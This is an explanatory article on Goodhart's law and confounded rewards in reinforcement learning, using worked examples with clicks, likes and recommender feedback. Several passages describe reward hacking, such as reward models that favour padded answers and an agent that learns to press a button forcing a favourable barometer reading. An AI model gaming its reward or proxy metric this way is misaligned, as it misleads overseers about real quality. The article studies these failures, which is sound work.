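# Goodhart's law and confounded rewards in reinforcement learning

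## What is a confounded performance metric?

A performance metric is a measured outcome, such as clicks, likes or citations, that stands in for a quality nobody measures directly. In everyday usage, the metric is confounded when something other than that quality, such as popularity, also affects it. Economists and statisticians have worried about such measures for decades, and they are now a practical concern in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system tries out actions, receives a numerical reward for each and shifts towards those that earn high rewards. Anything that raises the reward shapes the system's behaviour, whether or not the designers intended it.

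*RLNVR* (Krishnan and Evans, 2025) describes a system of this kind. Its prototype, Walter, is a language model that writes posts about news articles for the social network Bluesky. Walter's training uses the likes, reposts and replies that people's posts have received there. Krishnan and Evans want Walter to write effective posts that provoke thoughtful replies, but engagement only partly reflects those qualities. They point out that ten likes mean something different for an account with 1,000 followers than for one with 100,000.

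In a simplified version of the case, likes alone are the score. The policy is the rule that chooses the system's outputs, here the language model. The reward is the number that training pushes up. The designers' intended objective is good writing, which they cannot measure, so they reward a proxy metric, likes. Testing every draft on real readers would be impractical, so Krishnan and Evans use logged data, which are records of what other people posted and how readers responded. Learning from these records is off-policy because other people chose the posts. A system that learned only from responses to its own current posts would be learning on-policy.

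A post the model has just written has no engagement data, so the logs alone cannot score it. The usual solution is a reward model, a second model that learns from past outcomes or preferences to predict the reward of new outputs. Walter uses a simpler method. The software turns each post into a list of 384 numbers that represent its meaning, compares a new draft with every logged post, and scores the draft by the highest product of similarity and past success. A draft can therefore score well by resembling a single successful post. If that post succeeded because a celebrity wrote it, the method rewards the draft for sounding like a celebrity. To guard against this, Krishnan and Evans subtract each account's recent average from its engagement before training.

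Large language models are usually trained with a version of this process called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first train the model to imitate human demonstrations, then train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers, and then optimise the policy against the reward model. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the final stage as a loop in which the policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy towards higher scores. A penalty discourages the policy from drifting away from a reference model, normally a frozen copy of the policy from before this stage. The penalty is a KL divergence, calculated by taking text the policy writes, dividing the probability the policy gives that text by the probability the reference model gives it, and averaging the logarithm of the ratio. It is zero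 when the two models agree and grows as they diverge. Developers include the penalty because the reward model is only a proxy, and optimising it too hard can lead to over-optimisation, where the score keeps rising after the intended objective has stopped improving.

A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), puts the mismatch in symbols. Write r\*(x, y) for what the developers want from output y in situation x, and r̃(x, y) for the proxy that training uses. The proxy gap is

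Δ(x, y) = r\*(x, y) − r̃(x, y).

The gap between the two rewards does no harm if it is the same for every output in a given situation, because both rewards still rank the outputs in the same order. It is therefore unclear how follower counts could mislead a system that writes for one account. The system cannot change how many followers the account has, and those followers raise the scores of good and bad drafts alike.

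### Confounders and other extraneous causes

They mislead it through the logs, where many accounts of different sizes wrote the posts. In the strict sense, a confounder is a common cause of the action taken and the outcome measured, which makes the action look better or worse than it is. Here the action is the style of a post and the outcome is its likes:

style ← followers → likes

There may also be an arrow from style to likes. The designers want to know about this effect, but the confounder makes it hard to detect.

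There is some evidence for both arrows in the diagram. *Predicting Social Media Engagement using Machine Learning* (Singh, Majumdar and Kumar, 2026) studied 32,456 Facebook posts from furniture brands. The brand's identity alone explained 68.8% of the variance in engagement, and the full model, which included text, images and timing, explained 81.8%. Not all of that 68.8% is extraneous, because brand identity covers more than audience size, including the brand's habitual style. *Predicting Engagement with Sponsored Content Across Account Types on Instagram* (de Sousa Lima and Goussevskaia, 2026) provides evidence for the arrow into style. It analysed over 15 million posts and found that personal accounts had the lowest median number of hashtags per post and organisations the highest. This is evidence about the type of account, not its follower count, so "followers" in the diagram is shorthand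 for who is posting.

A confounder could also explain a pattern in the furniture data. Posts with more hashtags tended to get more engagement, but posts with more hashtags than their brand normally used tended to get less. Perhaps brands with large audiences use more hashtags, so engagement due to audience size is attributed to the hashtags. Singh and colleagues prefer the explanation that hashtags increase engagement and sharp departures from a brand's established style reduce it. They report only associations, not causal effects, and these are consistent with both explanations.

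Statisticians traditionally called a variable a confounder if it was associated with both the action and the outcome. VanderWeele and Shpitser (2013), in *On the definition of a confounder*, explain why this will not do: some variables pass the test, and yet controlling for them introduces bias instead of removing it. They propose a stricter definition. A variable C that precedes the action is a confounder if controlling for C together with some set of other variables X removes all the confounding, while controlling for only part of that collection does not. When a set of variables S is enough to remove the confounding, the effect of an action A on an outcome Y is

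Σₛ [E(Y | A = 1, s) − E(Y | A = 0, s)] × pr(s).

Adjustment means comparing posts with and without the hashtags at equal follower counts, then averaging the differences, weighted by how common each follower count is.

Confounding can also enter through a reward model's training data. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) simulates a hidden variable that affects both the quality of a response and its length. Human preference in the simulation depends only on quality, but the reward model receives a noisy measurement of quality and the exact length. Length then provides information about quality beyond the noisy measurement, so the reward model gives it weight, and padding a response can raise its score. *Causal Reward Adjustment* (2025) applies the strict sense of confounding to mathematical reasoning and traces reward hacking to features that influence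 both the steps a system generates and the scores those steps receive.

Other writing uses the word more loosely. *Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Latent Selection* (2024) notes that "confounder" and even "common cause" have vague and varying meanings across literatures. In discussions of metrics, "confounder" often means anything besides quality that affects the metric. A better name for that wider class is extraneous cause. For example, suppose that posts about celebrities get more likes than posts about soil science, regardless of how well they are written, and that the system may choose its own topics. The topic is then part of the action and does not precede it, so it does not meet VanderWeele and Shpitser's definition of a confounder. Adjustment has no causal error to correct, because choosing to post about celebrities really does bring in more likes.

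A randomized experiment can distinguish a true confounder from a selectable extraneous cause. If hashtags have no effect, adding them to randomly chosen posts will not increase likes, but celebrity posts will still get more likes when topics are assigned at random. With a true confounder, the designers have a false belief about what raises the metric, which better data can correct, and the resulting failure is misplaced credit. When the extraneous cause is selectable, the designers are right about what raises the metric, but the metric is the wrong thing to raise, and the failure is that the system chooses the extraneous cause. The same variable can change roles. For example, followers would become selectable if the system could choose which of a company's accounts to post from. Popularity feedback is another possible failure when the policy's own posts attract the followers.

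### Goodhart's law and its variants

Goodhart's law, the general observation that measures become unreliable under pressure, gets its name from monetary policy. Around 1970 Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, helped estimate a stable statistical relationship between the money people held, their incomes and interest rates. The Bank used that work as one argument for ending direct controls on lending. Within a couple of years the relationship had broken down for broad money, the Bank's preferred measure. In *Whither Now?*, Goodhart (1997) recalls that such equations became unreliable in most developed countries at the time, and that the worst failure was almost always in whichever definition of money the central bank had chosen as its indicator. He made this point in what he calls a jocular footnote for a 1975 conference in Sydney, whose papers the Reserve Bank of Australia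 published the following year. In the wording usually cited, a pattern found in past statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" by people who want to use it for control.

The popular wording of Goodhart's law came later, from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. In *'Improving ratings'*, a 1997 paper on auditing in British universities, she wrote, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," adapting a line by Keith Hoskin. The American psychologist Donald Campbell had meanwhile reached a similar law from the evaluation of social programmes: the more weight decisions put on a quantitative indicator, the more people will corrupt it, and the more it will distort the process it monitors. One of Campbell's cases was a schooling experiment in Texarkana, where contractors who were paid according to pupils' gains in test scores taught the answers to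 the test.

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts the failures that Goodhart's law describes into four variants. The basketball examples are Garrabrant's, from *New paper*, an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

- Regressional: selecting for a proxy also selects for the difference between the proxy and the goal. Height helps in basketball, but a random seven-footer would probably not play as well as the best player, who is shorter.
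- Extremal: at extreme values of the proxy, the relationship seen in ordinary cases may not hold. The tallest man on record, at 8 feet 11 inches, needed leg braces to walk.
- Causal: the proxy and the goal go together, but acting on the proxy does not move the goal. Someone who wants to be taller notices that basketball players are tall and takes up basketball.
- Adversarial: optimising a proxy gives people with other aims a reason to exploit it. Aspiring professionals lie about their height.

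Manheim and Garrabrant divide the causal variant by where someone intervenes. In a shared cause intervention, one factor drives both the goal and the metric, and someone changes that factor. Their example is a teacher who trains pupils in general test-taking skills when scores on two tests have tended to be correlated. Scores may rise on both tests, but the correlation will weaken, because a trait that used to move them together no longer varies much. The pupils need not be worse off, but further selection on the metric becomes less useful. In an intermediary intervention, the goal affects the metric through a middle step, which the person sets directly. If good writing earns reposts and reposts earn likes, paying for reposts will raise likes without changing the writing. In metric manipulation, the person changes the metric itself, as when a teacher alters the grades.

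A confounder, in the strict sense, is a shared cause of the action and the metric, and it need not be related to the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant use "shared cause" differently, for something that affects both the goal and the metric.

A confounded metric can produce most of these failures even when no one misbehaves. Regressional failure is nearly automatic. Manheim and Garrabrant describe an "ignored additional cause", where the metric equals the goal plus another factor X plus noise. If X is follower count, selecting the most-liked posts from a log partly selects for the largest accounts. The failure becomes extremal if X is distributed differently from the error that the designers assumed, and follower counts are far from normally distributed. Of the 302,392 personal accounts with at least 1,000 followers that de Sousa Lima and Goussevskaia classified, about two thirds had fewer than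 100,000, while 4% had a million or more. Among individual creators, a post's content predicted engagement least well in that top group, so the posts with the most likes are a poor guide to what good writing looks like.

Causal failures can arise from either sort of extraneous cause. Suppose a reward model has learned from confounded logs that hashtags bring likes. A policy that adds hashtags then raises the predicted score without changing real likes or the quality of the writing. This amounts to metric manipulation, with the predicted score as the metric. Choosing popular topics corresponds to what Manheim and Garrabrant call the cobra effect, after a story in which colonial authorities in India paid for dead cobras and people began to breed them. In their model, an agent under an incentive finds and changes a cause of the metric that was constant or unobserved when the regulator chose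 the metric. Designers create these conditions when they check likes against quality only on science posts and then let the system choose its topics.

Manheim and Garrabrant classify the cobra effect as adversarial Goodhart because a second agent responds to the incentive, though they describe the mechanism as causal. In a later post on the forum LessWrong, Mateusz presents a scheme of causal diagrams and credits the ideas to Justin. That scheme would class the cobra effect as regressional, because the intervention affects the measure directly as well as through the target. The causal structure matters more than the label. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026), which still uses the four variants, takes from this literature that the gap is a property of the proxy and not of the optimiser's intent. Adversarial failure in the ordinary sense does require another party,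 such as account owners who buy likes once they learn that a system copies well-liked posts. Krishnan and Evans include such cases in their definition of a non-verified reward, which lists "gameable" alongside noisy and biased.

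## How does optimising a confounded metric lead a policy astray?

The small worked examples below, with invented numbers, show the differences between misplaced credit, choosing the extraneous cause and popularity feedback. In each, the designers want quality but reward clicks, which popularity also increases.

### Misplaced credit

Suppose a company trains a policy to write posts, using a log of what many accounts have posted in the past. Every post gets 10 clicks, plus another 10 if the account is popular, minus 2 if the author used style A, a breathless way of writing that puts some readers off. The alternative is the plainer style B. Half the accounts are popular. Popular accounts use style A 80% of the time, and the others use it 20% of the time. A log of 100 posts then looks like this:

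| | Style A | Style B |
|---|---|---|
| Popular accounts | 40 posts, 18 clicks each | 10 posts, 20 clicks each |
| Other accounts | 10 posts, 8 clicks each | 40 posts, 10 clicks each |
| Average clicks | 16 | 12 |

Style A gets fewer clicks than style B on both popular accounts and the others, yet its overall average is four clicks higher. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. A policy that learns from the overall averages will always write in style A, and its designers will expect 16 clicks a post. But the policy writes for all the accounts, only half of which are popular, so it gets 13. Optimising for clicks has therefore lowered the average from 14 to 13, whereas using style B throughout would have raised it to 15. If the two-click difference between the styles reflects worse writing in style A, the training has lowered quality too.

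The mistake comes from who wrote the posts. Popular accounts wrote 80% of the style A posts but only 20% of the style B posts, so the gap between the averages is

16 − 12 = −2 + 10 × (0.8 − 0.2).

The −2 is the real effect of the style, and the remaining 6 is the effect of popularity. If popular accounts used style A 60% of the time and other accounts used it 40% of the time, the two effects would cancel and the styles would look equally good. A bigger log would not help, because a million posts collected in the same way would have the same averages.

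Adjustment recovers the right answer from the same 100 posts. Write M for the metric and p for the popularity of the account. The value of an action is then

Σₚ P(p) × E[M | action, p].

For style A this gives ½ × 18 + ½ × 8 = 13, and for style B ½ × 20 + ½ × 10 = 15. These are the clicks each style would really bring. The formula weights the four click counts by how common each kind of account is, while the raw averages weight the same counts by how often each kind of account used the style.

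Que, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Causality-aware Graph Aggregation Weight Estimator for Popularity Debiasing in Top-K Recommendation*, give the two conditions under which adjusting for a variable works. The variable must not be a consequence of the action, and it must block every path between action and outcome that has an arrow pointing into the action. Account popularity meets both conditions, since the only such path is style ← popularity → clicks, but we can adjust for it only if it was recorded. Without the popularity column, the log is equally consistent with popularity being irrelevant and style A really adding four clicks. *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) states the general result that, with an unrecorded confounder, logged data cannot determine a policy's exact value.

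Reversals like this also occur in real data. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2012) describes a well-known medical case. Open surgery for kidney stones succeeded in 78% of 350 patients, and a less invasive procedure succeeded in 83% of another 350. But doctors had mostly chosen the less invasive procedure for small stones, which are easier to treat. Surgery did better on both small stones (93% against 87%) and large ones (73% against 69%). Using the adjustment formula to account for stone size gives overall success rates of 83% for surgery and 78% for the other procedure, the reverse of the unadjusted rates.

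Bottou and colleagues found the same pattern in advertising data from Microsoft's search engine, Bing. In two groups of 2,000 search pages, users clicked on the second advertisement 7.5% of the time when the one above it had a high predicted click rate, and 6.2% of the time when the one above had a low rate. The difference reversed when Bottou and colleagues split the pages by the second advertisement's own predicted click rate. Where that rate was low, users clicked on the advertisement 4.8% of the time under a strong one and 5.1% under a weak one. Where it was high, the figures were 15.6% and 18.1%. The overall difference is therefore poor evidence that placing ordinary advertisements under strong ones brings more clicks. It probably arose because people who are shopping click on advertisements in every position. This example is weaker evidence of a reversal than the kidney stone data,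 because the predicted click rate is only a stand-in for what the user wanted, and Bottou and colleagues warn that unknown confounders might reverse the conclusion again.

The error from confounding can be much larger than a few percentage points. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) describes a hypothetical clinic with two treatments, 0 and 1, whose patients' ages are spread evenly on a scale from 0 to 1. Patients recover on treatment 0 if their age is below 0.4, and on treatment 1 if it is below 0.4 − Δ, where Δ is positive. Treatment 0 is therefore better, but the doctors give it only to the oldest fifth of patients. If Δ is 0.2, nobody in the log recovers on treatment 0, while 25% recover on treatment 1. Treatment 0 would cure 40% of patients if everyone received it, and treatment 1 would cure 20%. A policy chosen by the logged recovery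 rates would give everyone treatment 1 and cure 20%, the same share as the doctors. Adjusting for age would not help, because the log contains no younger patients on treatment 0.

Confounding can also make a good action look ordinary. In another model from Bareinboim and colleagues, a manager decides each day whether to restock a shop, and unrecorded operating errors affect both the decision and the day's profit. The log shows an average profit of 0.1 a day at every stock level, whether or not the manager restocked. A rule that bases this decision on the stock level alone would earn 0.82 a day, but the logged averages give no reason to try it.

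Reinforcement learning can make such errors worse when decisions come in sequence. Many algorithms value an action by adding its immediate reward to the estimated value of what comes next, so a biased estimate at one step also affects the estimates for earlier steps. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that this bias can grow with the number of steps. The consequences can be more serious than a few lost clicks. *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement* (Kallus and Zhou, 2018) used observational data to learn policies for personalising hormone replacement therapy, then checked them against a randomised experiment. It found that standard methods, which assume no hidden confounding, could produce policies that did harm.

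### Choosing the extraneous cause

Suppose the policy writes posts for a single account and can choose their topic. Each post gets one click per unit of quality, plus clicks from the topic's popularity. A post on a popular topic has quality 4 and gets 10 clicks from popularity, for a total of 14. A post on a niche topic has quality 8 and gets 2 clicks from popularity, for a total of 10. The policy starts with an equal mix, which averages 12 clicks and quality 6. Training on clicks then moves it to the popular topic, which raises clicks to 14 and lowers quality to 4.

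If s is the share of posts on the popular topic, average clicks are 10 + 4s and average quality is 8 − 4s, so raising s increases clicks and reduces quality by the same amount. The policy shifts towards the popular topic because that topic's advantage in popularity, 8, is larger than its disadvantage in quality, 4.

As with the celebrity posts, the estimates here are correct, so adjustment has no error to remove. Better causal inference about clicks would only make the policy more likely to choose the popular topic.

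The designers could easily have missed the problem when they chose the metric, because within either topic each extra unit of quality brings exactly one extra click. Clicks therefore track quality perfectly until the policy can change topic. The cobra effect that Manheim and Garrabrant describe arises in the same way.

*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* argues that reward hacking is a causal error that statistical methods can correct. This is plausible when a reward model rewards the wrong feature, such as the length of an answer. It does not fit the topic example, where the policy has correctly learned what causes clicks. The paper proposes using randomly assigned response templates to estimate how response quality affects people's true preferences. The formula for that estimate includes the true preferences, so designers who have only clicks cannot calculate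 it. If they could measure true preferences, they would have less need for clicks.

Medical statisticians call a closely related problem the surrogate paradox. A surrogate is an early measurement, such as blood pressure, that stands in for an outcome that takes longer to observe, such as survival. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) defines the paradox as a case where a treatment raises the surrogate on average, and raising the surrogate raises the outcome on average, yet the treatment lowers the outcome. The topic example is not strictly a case of this, because clicks do not cause quality, but the same practical lesson applies. A positive association between surrogate and outcome does not guarantee that a treatment will move both in the same direction. VanderWeele showed this in 2013, as *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable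 Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (2026) recounts.

*Long-Term Causal Inference with Imperfect Surrogates using Many Weak Experiments* (2023) describes how a change to a subscription streaming service might greatly increase viewing among subscribers who were unlikely to leave, and slightly reduce it among those who were close to leaving. In an invented example, 80 loyal subscribers each watch two more hours a week, 20 wavering ones each watch half an hour less, and three of the wavering ones cancel. Total viewing rises by 150 hours a week, so a company that rewarded viewing would keep the change despite losing three customers.

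This may not be a failure, because the audience may value popularity itself. Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues (2023), in *Ranking with Popularity Bias*, point out that people may value a film more when they can discuss it with friends who have seen it. They model a user's benefit as quality plus c times popularity, where c is how much popularity is worth. In the topic example, readers then get 4 + 10c from the popular topic and 8 + 2c from the niche topic, so the popular topic is better for them if c is above 0.5. Whether the policy has gone astray depends on what the designers wanted, which can't be determined from clicks.

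### Popularity feedback

The topics' popularity did not change in the last example, but in many systems the policy's choices change what is popular. Suppose a recommender has two items, X with quality 5 and popularity 3, and Y with quality 6 and popularity 1. Each item's score is its quality plus its popularity, which is also the number of clicks it gets each time it is shown. Each showing adds 1 to the item's popularity. A greedy policy, which always shows the item with the highest current score, starts with X because X scores 8 and Y scores 7. It then keeps showing X, because each showing raises X's score while Y's stays at 7.

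| | Score of X | Score of Y |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 5 + 3 = 8 | 6 + 1 = 7 |
| After five showings of X | 5 + 8 = 13 | 6 + 1 = 7 |
| After five showings of Y instead | 5 + 3 = 8 | 6 + 6 = 12 |

X's lead has grown from one click to six, although Y is the better item. The scores of 13 and 7 mostly reflect which item the policy happened to favour, so anyone who took them as a measure of quality would wrongly think X far superior. If the policy had shown Y five times instead, Y would have scored 12 and X 8, and the same person would have preferred Y.

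The greedy policy collects 50 clicks over those five showings (8 + 9 + 10 + 11 + 12), compared with 45 for showing Y. But users get five items of quality 5 when they could have had five of quality 6. If popularity could grow forever, X would stay one click ahead and the greedy policy would keep maximising the metric.

More realistically, popularity levels off, and then the greedy policy can lose on clicks as well. Suppose neither item's popularity can go above 8. X stays at 13 clicks per showing, while Y could eventually reach 14. But the first showing of Y would bring only 7 clicks, and the policy would lose 21 clicks in total before Y caught up with X. Y would need 28 showings to break even. A greedy policy chooses the item that brings the most clicks on the next showing, so it never switches to Y.

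Tennenholtz and colleagues study a richer version of this problem, in which a user's inclination to choose an item is the sum of its quality, its popularity and the advantage of its position on the page. Popularity grows with each choice, up to a ceiling. A recommender's regret is the total benefit users would have had from the best possible recommender minus the benefit they got. They prove that for any ranking algorithm, there is some case in which regret grows in proportion to the number of recommendations, so the algorithm never learns to match the best one.

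The proof relies on two worlds that produce the same clicks. They differ by a small quantity that the proof leaves general. If that quantity is 0.1, one item in the first world has quality 0.1 and a popularity ceiling of 0.9, and the other has quality −0.1 and a ceiling of 1.1. In the second world the items swap these values. Once popularity has reached its ceiling, quality and popularity add up to 1 for both items in both worlds, so a user offered either item alone will choose it about 73% of the time. From then on, clicks contain no information about which item is better. However, Tennenholtz and colleagues also show that an algorithm that explores can separate quality from popularity if the two vary differently enough across users.

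Their simulations show that luck can determine which items stay at the top of a recommender's ranking. One simulated recommender ranks items by how often users have chosen them, and its users respond to quality and position but not to popularity. In one run, good items reached the top early and stayed there. In another, poor items got there first and also stayed, because their high position brought them more choices. *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (2020) reviews other researchers' simulations, in which feedback likewise makes popular items more popular and unpopular items less popular.

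Feedback can also lead to misplaced credit. Que and colleagues note that the recommender that collects a log partly determines how popular items are in it. If that recommender preferred popular items, popularity influenced both what it showed and what users clicked, so popularity is a confounder in the strict sense for anyone who trains on the log. It is valid to adjust for an item's popularity just before each showing, because that showing did not cause it, but not for the item's final popularity, which the showings helped to produce. The example with X and Y has a more basic problem, because the greedy policy never showed Y and so the log has no clicks on Y to compare with those on X.

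### When a confounder does no harm

Even a very large outside influence on the metric can be harmless. In the style example, if popular accounts and the others had both used style A half the time, the raw averages in the log would have been 13 and 15, the correct values. Popularity would still have added 10 clicks to half the posts, but it would have raised both styles' averages equally.

It is not enough for the influence to be unrelated to the actions in the log. It also has to stay out of the policy's reach, both now and later, or the policy can choose it or build it up. Dietterich, Trimponias and Chen (2018), in *Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, prove a version of this for decisions made in sequence. Their example is a mobile phone network, where the reward is lower when more users suffer from slow connections. Demand depends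 on news, special events and traffic accidents, none of which the network controls. They assume that actions cannot affect these outside conditions, and that the reward is the sum of a part that depends only on the outside conditions and a part that the actions can influence. The total value then splits in the same way:

V = V(outside) + V(controllable).

The policy can change only the second term, so whatever policy maximises that term also maximises the total.

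The remaining problem is noise. Dietterich and colleagues use a standard bound on the number of trials needed to estimate a policy's value: the variance of the reward divided by δε², where ε is the acceptable error and δ is the acceptable chance of exceeding it. In the style example, account popularity alone gives clicks a variance of 25. To estimate a style's value to within half a click, with at most a 5% chance of a larger error, the bound gives 25 / (0.05 × 0.25) = 2,000 posts. If the designers could subtract the effect of popularity, one post would be enough, because nothing else in the example varies.

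The assumption that the outside influence adds to the reward matters. Suppose instead that it multiplies the reward, so that large accounts get 10 clicks for each unit of quality and small accounts get 1, with equal numbers of each. Style A has quality 4 on large accounts and 8 on small ones, while style B has quality 5 on both. Style A is better on average, at 6 against 5, but it gets (40 + 8) / 2 = 24 clicks, while style B gets (50 + 5) / 2 = 27.5. Because large accounts count for more in the total, a policy that has to use one style everywhere will pick B, even if it learns from a perfect experiment and cannot affect the size of any account. A policy that could choose a style for each account separately would correctly pick B for large accounts and A for small ones.

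### Which errors a randomised trial reveals

Randomised trials, the usual way to check a causal claim, do not detect all of these failures. If the company in the first example assigned styles to posts at random, it would see 13 clicks for style A and 15 for style B, and the misplaced credit would be obvious. If it assigned topics at random, it would see 14 and 10, as the policy had predicted. This second trial would reveal the problem only if someone also measured quality.

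With popularity feedback, the result of a trial depends on when it begins. In a trial that began after five showings of X, X would get 13 clicks to Y's 7, and the greedy policy would seem correct. If the two items had equal popularity at the start, Y would get one more click than X.

Trials also have practical limits. Bottou and colleagues say that a trial of a change to an advertising system typically takes a couple of months and requires engineers to build the change fully. Users are easy to divide at random, but advertisers compete with one another in the same auctions, and randomising users and advertisers at once is probably impossible. Designers therefore often go back to the logs, where misplaced credit arises.

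| Route | Does the metric really rise? | Does quality fall? | Do randomised trials reveal the error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misplaced credit | No. Clicks fall from 14 to 13, when the designers expected 16 | Yes, if the lost clicks reflect worse writing | Yes |
| Choosing the extraneous cause | Yes, from 12 to 14 | Yes, from 6 to 4 | Only if they measure quality as well as clicks |
| Popularity feedback | Yes, from 8 to 13, though the better item could reach 14 if popularity levels off at 8 | Yes, relative to showing the better item: 5 per showing instead of 6 | Only if the items start with equal popularity, or the trial measures quality |

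## Does an agent that learns by trial and error avoid the mistake?

An agent that chooses its own actions usually avoids misplaced credit. The error in the log of posts arose because popular accounts used style A more often than other accounts did. A policy that picks styles at random, with no information about the accounts, removes the link between popularity and style.

Statisticians write E[clicks | style A] for the average clicks on posts that happen to be in style A, which is 16 in that example, and E[clicks | do(style A)] for the average if someone set the style to A, which is 13. Bareinboim and colleagues call the two kinds of knowledge "seeing" and "doing". On a causal diagram, setting the action removes the arrow from the confounder to the action. *Best Arm Identification with Unknown Post-Action Context Distribution* (2026) uses this fact in an algorithm for finding the best action.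 The algorithm keeps its guarantees when a hidden confounder distorts the observational data, because it learns only from its own interventions.

### Why the confounder cancels out

The mathematics is simplest for policy-gradient methods, a large family of reinforcement learning algorithms. Write π(a | s) for the probability that the policy takes action a in situation s, where s is everything the agent can see. After each trial, the algorithm changes the policy's parameters by an amount proportional to

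reward × ∇ log π(a | s).

The second factor is the direction that makes the action just taken more likely, so actions that earn high rewards become more common. Now suppose that part of the reward, b, does not depend on the action. Its average contribution to the update is

Σₐ π(a | s) × b × ∇ log π(a | s) = b × Σₐ ∇π(a | s) = b × ∇1 = 0.

The first step holds because ∇ log π equals ∇π divided by π. The last holds because the probabilities of all the actions add up to 1 for any parameters, so a change that makes one action more likely makes others less likely by the same total. The result is the same if b varies with a hidden factor, as long as that factor is independent of the action given s.

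The earlier example shows the cancellation in numbers. Suppose the policy uses style A with probability p, and training adjusts p directly. Then ∇ log π is 1/p for a post in style A and −1/(1 − p) for one in style B. When p is one half, these are 2 and −2, and each kind of post contributes:

| | Style A | Style B |
|---|---|---|
| Popular accounts | 18 × 2 = 36 | 20 × (−2) = −40 |
| Other accounts | 8 × 2 = 16 | 10 × (−2) = −20 |

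If the policy chooses the styles itself, the four kinds of post are equally common and the average contribution is −2, the real effect of style A. In the log, style A posts from popular accounts and style B posts from other accounts each make up 40% of the total, and the other two kinds make up 10% each. With those shares, the same calculation gives +4, the false advantage that misled the policy before.

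The confounder still adds noise, because individual contributions range from −40 to 36 while the effect is only −2. Practitioners reduce this noise by subtracting from each reward a baseline that does not depend on the action. By the same identity, this leaves the average update unchanged. Subtracting the overall average of 14 clicks narrows the range to between −12 and 8. Subtracting 19 clicks for posts on popular accounts and 9 for the rest makes every contribution −2.

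All this requires that the action depend only on s and chance. Software that draws its own actions meets this condition, but a system whose advice people can ignore may not. *Compliance-Aware Bandits* (2016) gives a hypothetical example in which rich patients are healthier and always take a treatment, while poor patients take it only if a doctor prescribes it. Even if doctors prescribed at random, the people taking the treatment would be richer and healthier than those not taking it. An agent would overrate the treatment if it compared patients who took it with patients who did not, but it could safely compare patients who got a prescription with patients who did not.

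### The dog and the barometer

Ashton (2020), in *Causal Campbell-Goodhart's law and Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether standard algorithms make a causal mistake of this general kind. In the test problem, a dog in Scotland wants to go for a walk. Air pressure is either high or low. High pressure is followed by sun 90% of the time, and low pressure by rain 90% of the time. The dog cannot observe the pressure, but it can see a barometer that is right 90% of the time. The barometer has a button that forces the next reading to be high:

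button → barometer reading ← pressure → weather

In each period the dog can wait, press the button, leave with a coat or leave without one. Leaving ends the problem. The dog earns 8 for walking in the sun without a coat and 4 for walking in the rain with one, and loses 8 if it makes the wrong choice about the coat. It loses 1 each time it waits or presses the button.

In the first experiment, pressure is high or low with equal probability in every period, regardless of what came before. After a genuine high reading, the chance of sun is 82%, so leaving without a coat earns 5.12 on average. The best strategy is to wait for a high reading, which takes one extra period on average and so earns about 4.12. Pressing the button after a low reading produces a high reading that carries no information, and the chance of sun is then 50%. A dog that presses the button and leaves without a coat earns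 about 2.06 overall. Ignoring the button and putting on a coat whenever the reading is low would earn more, about 3.48.

Ashton trained two algorithms, DQN and A2C, with their default settings. DQN stores past steps and repeatedly draws batches of them to estimate the value of each action. It is off-policy, because many of the stored steps come from earlier versions of the policy or from random exploration. A2C is on-policy and learns only from steps the current policy has just taken. DQN trained for 100,000 episodes and A2C, which needs less data, for 20,000. Ashton trained each algorithm ten times with the pressure hidden and ten times with it visible, then measured the average reward over 10,000 episodes.

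| | Pressure visible | Pressure hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, DQN | 5.39 | 2.05 (pressed the button in 10 of 10 runs) |
| Experiment 1, A2C | 4.80 | 4.15 (pressed it in none) |
| Experiment 2, DQN | 4.60 | 0.87 (pressed it in 10 of 10) |
| Experiment 2, A2C | 4.58 | 3.58 (pressed it in none) |

With the pressure hidden, DQN always learned to press the button after a low reading, and A2C always learned to wait. This was not because A2C was the better algorithm in general, since with the pressure visible, DQN found the best strategy in all ten runs and A2C in only seven.

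In the second experiment, pressure had a 75% chance of staying the same from one period to the next. Low pressure tended to persist, so waiting and pressing the button both became worse options. After a low reading and a press, the chance of sun was only 34%. The current weather also became a useful clue to the pressure. In every run, A2C found the best strategy, which was to choose the coat by the barometer but wait one period if the reading was low and the weather was fine. DQN pressed the button after every low reading in eight runs. In the other two, it pressed unless the barometer and the weather were both good.

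Ashton hypothesizes that DQN makes the mistake because its memory does not record how a reading came about, so rewards that followed genuine high readings mix with rewards that followed forced ones. As long as a high reading seems more valuable than a low one, pressing the button will seem better than waiting, because pressing always produces a high reading and waiting produces one only half the time. On this account, A2C avoids the mistake because it learns from a single policy at a time, and that policy determines whether the dog has pressed the button.

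Ashton found A2C's success surprising and says it could be an artefact of the problem. He did not test whether DQN would succeed without its memory. He suggests that including past actions in what the dog sees might prevent the mistake. Another difference between the algorithms could also explain the result. DQN scores a press by the estimated value of the reading it leads to, while A2C, with its usual settings, adds up actual rewards over several steps. In such a short problem, those steps often include the walk itself. An off-policy algorithm that did the same might also have learned to leave the button alone.

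The experiment also resembles the problem of likes and clicks less than it seems to. The misleading quantity is the barometer reading, which the dog observes but is not rewarded for. The dog's reward is the one its designer intended, so a dog that presses the button gets disappointing walks, and an algorithm that attributes them correctly will stop pressing it. If Ashton had rewarded the dog for high readings, pressing the button would have earned the reward, and training with A2C would not have discouraged it.

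### When the hidden factor changes the best action

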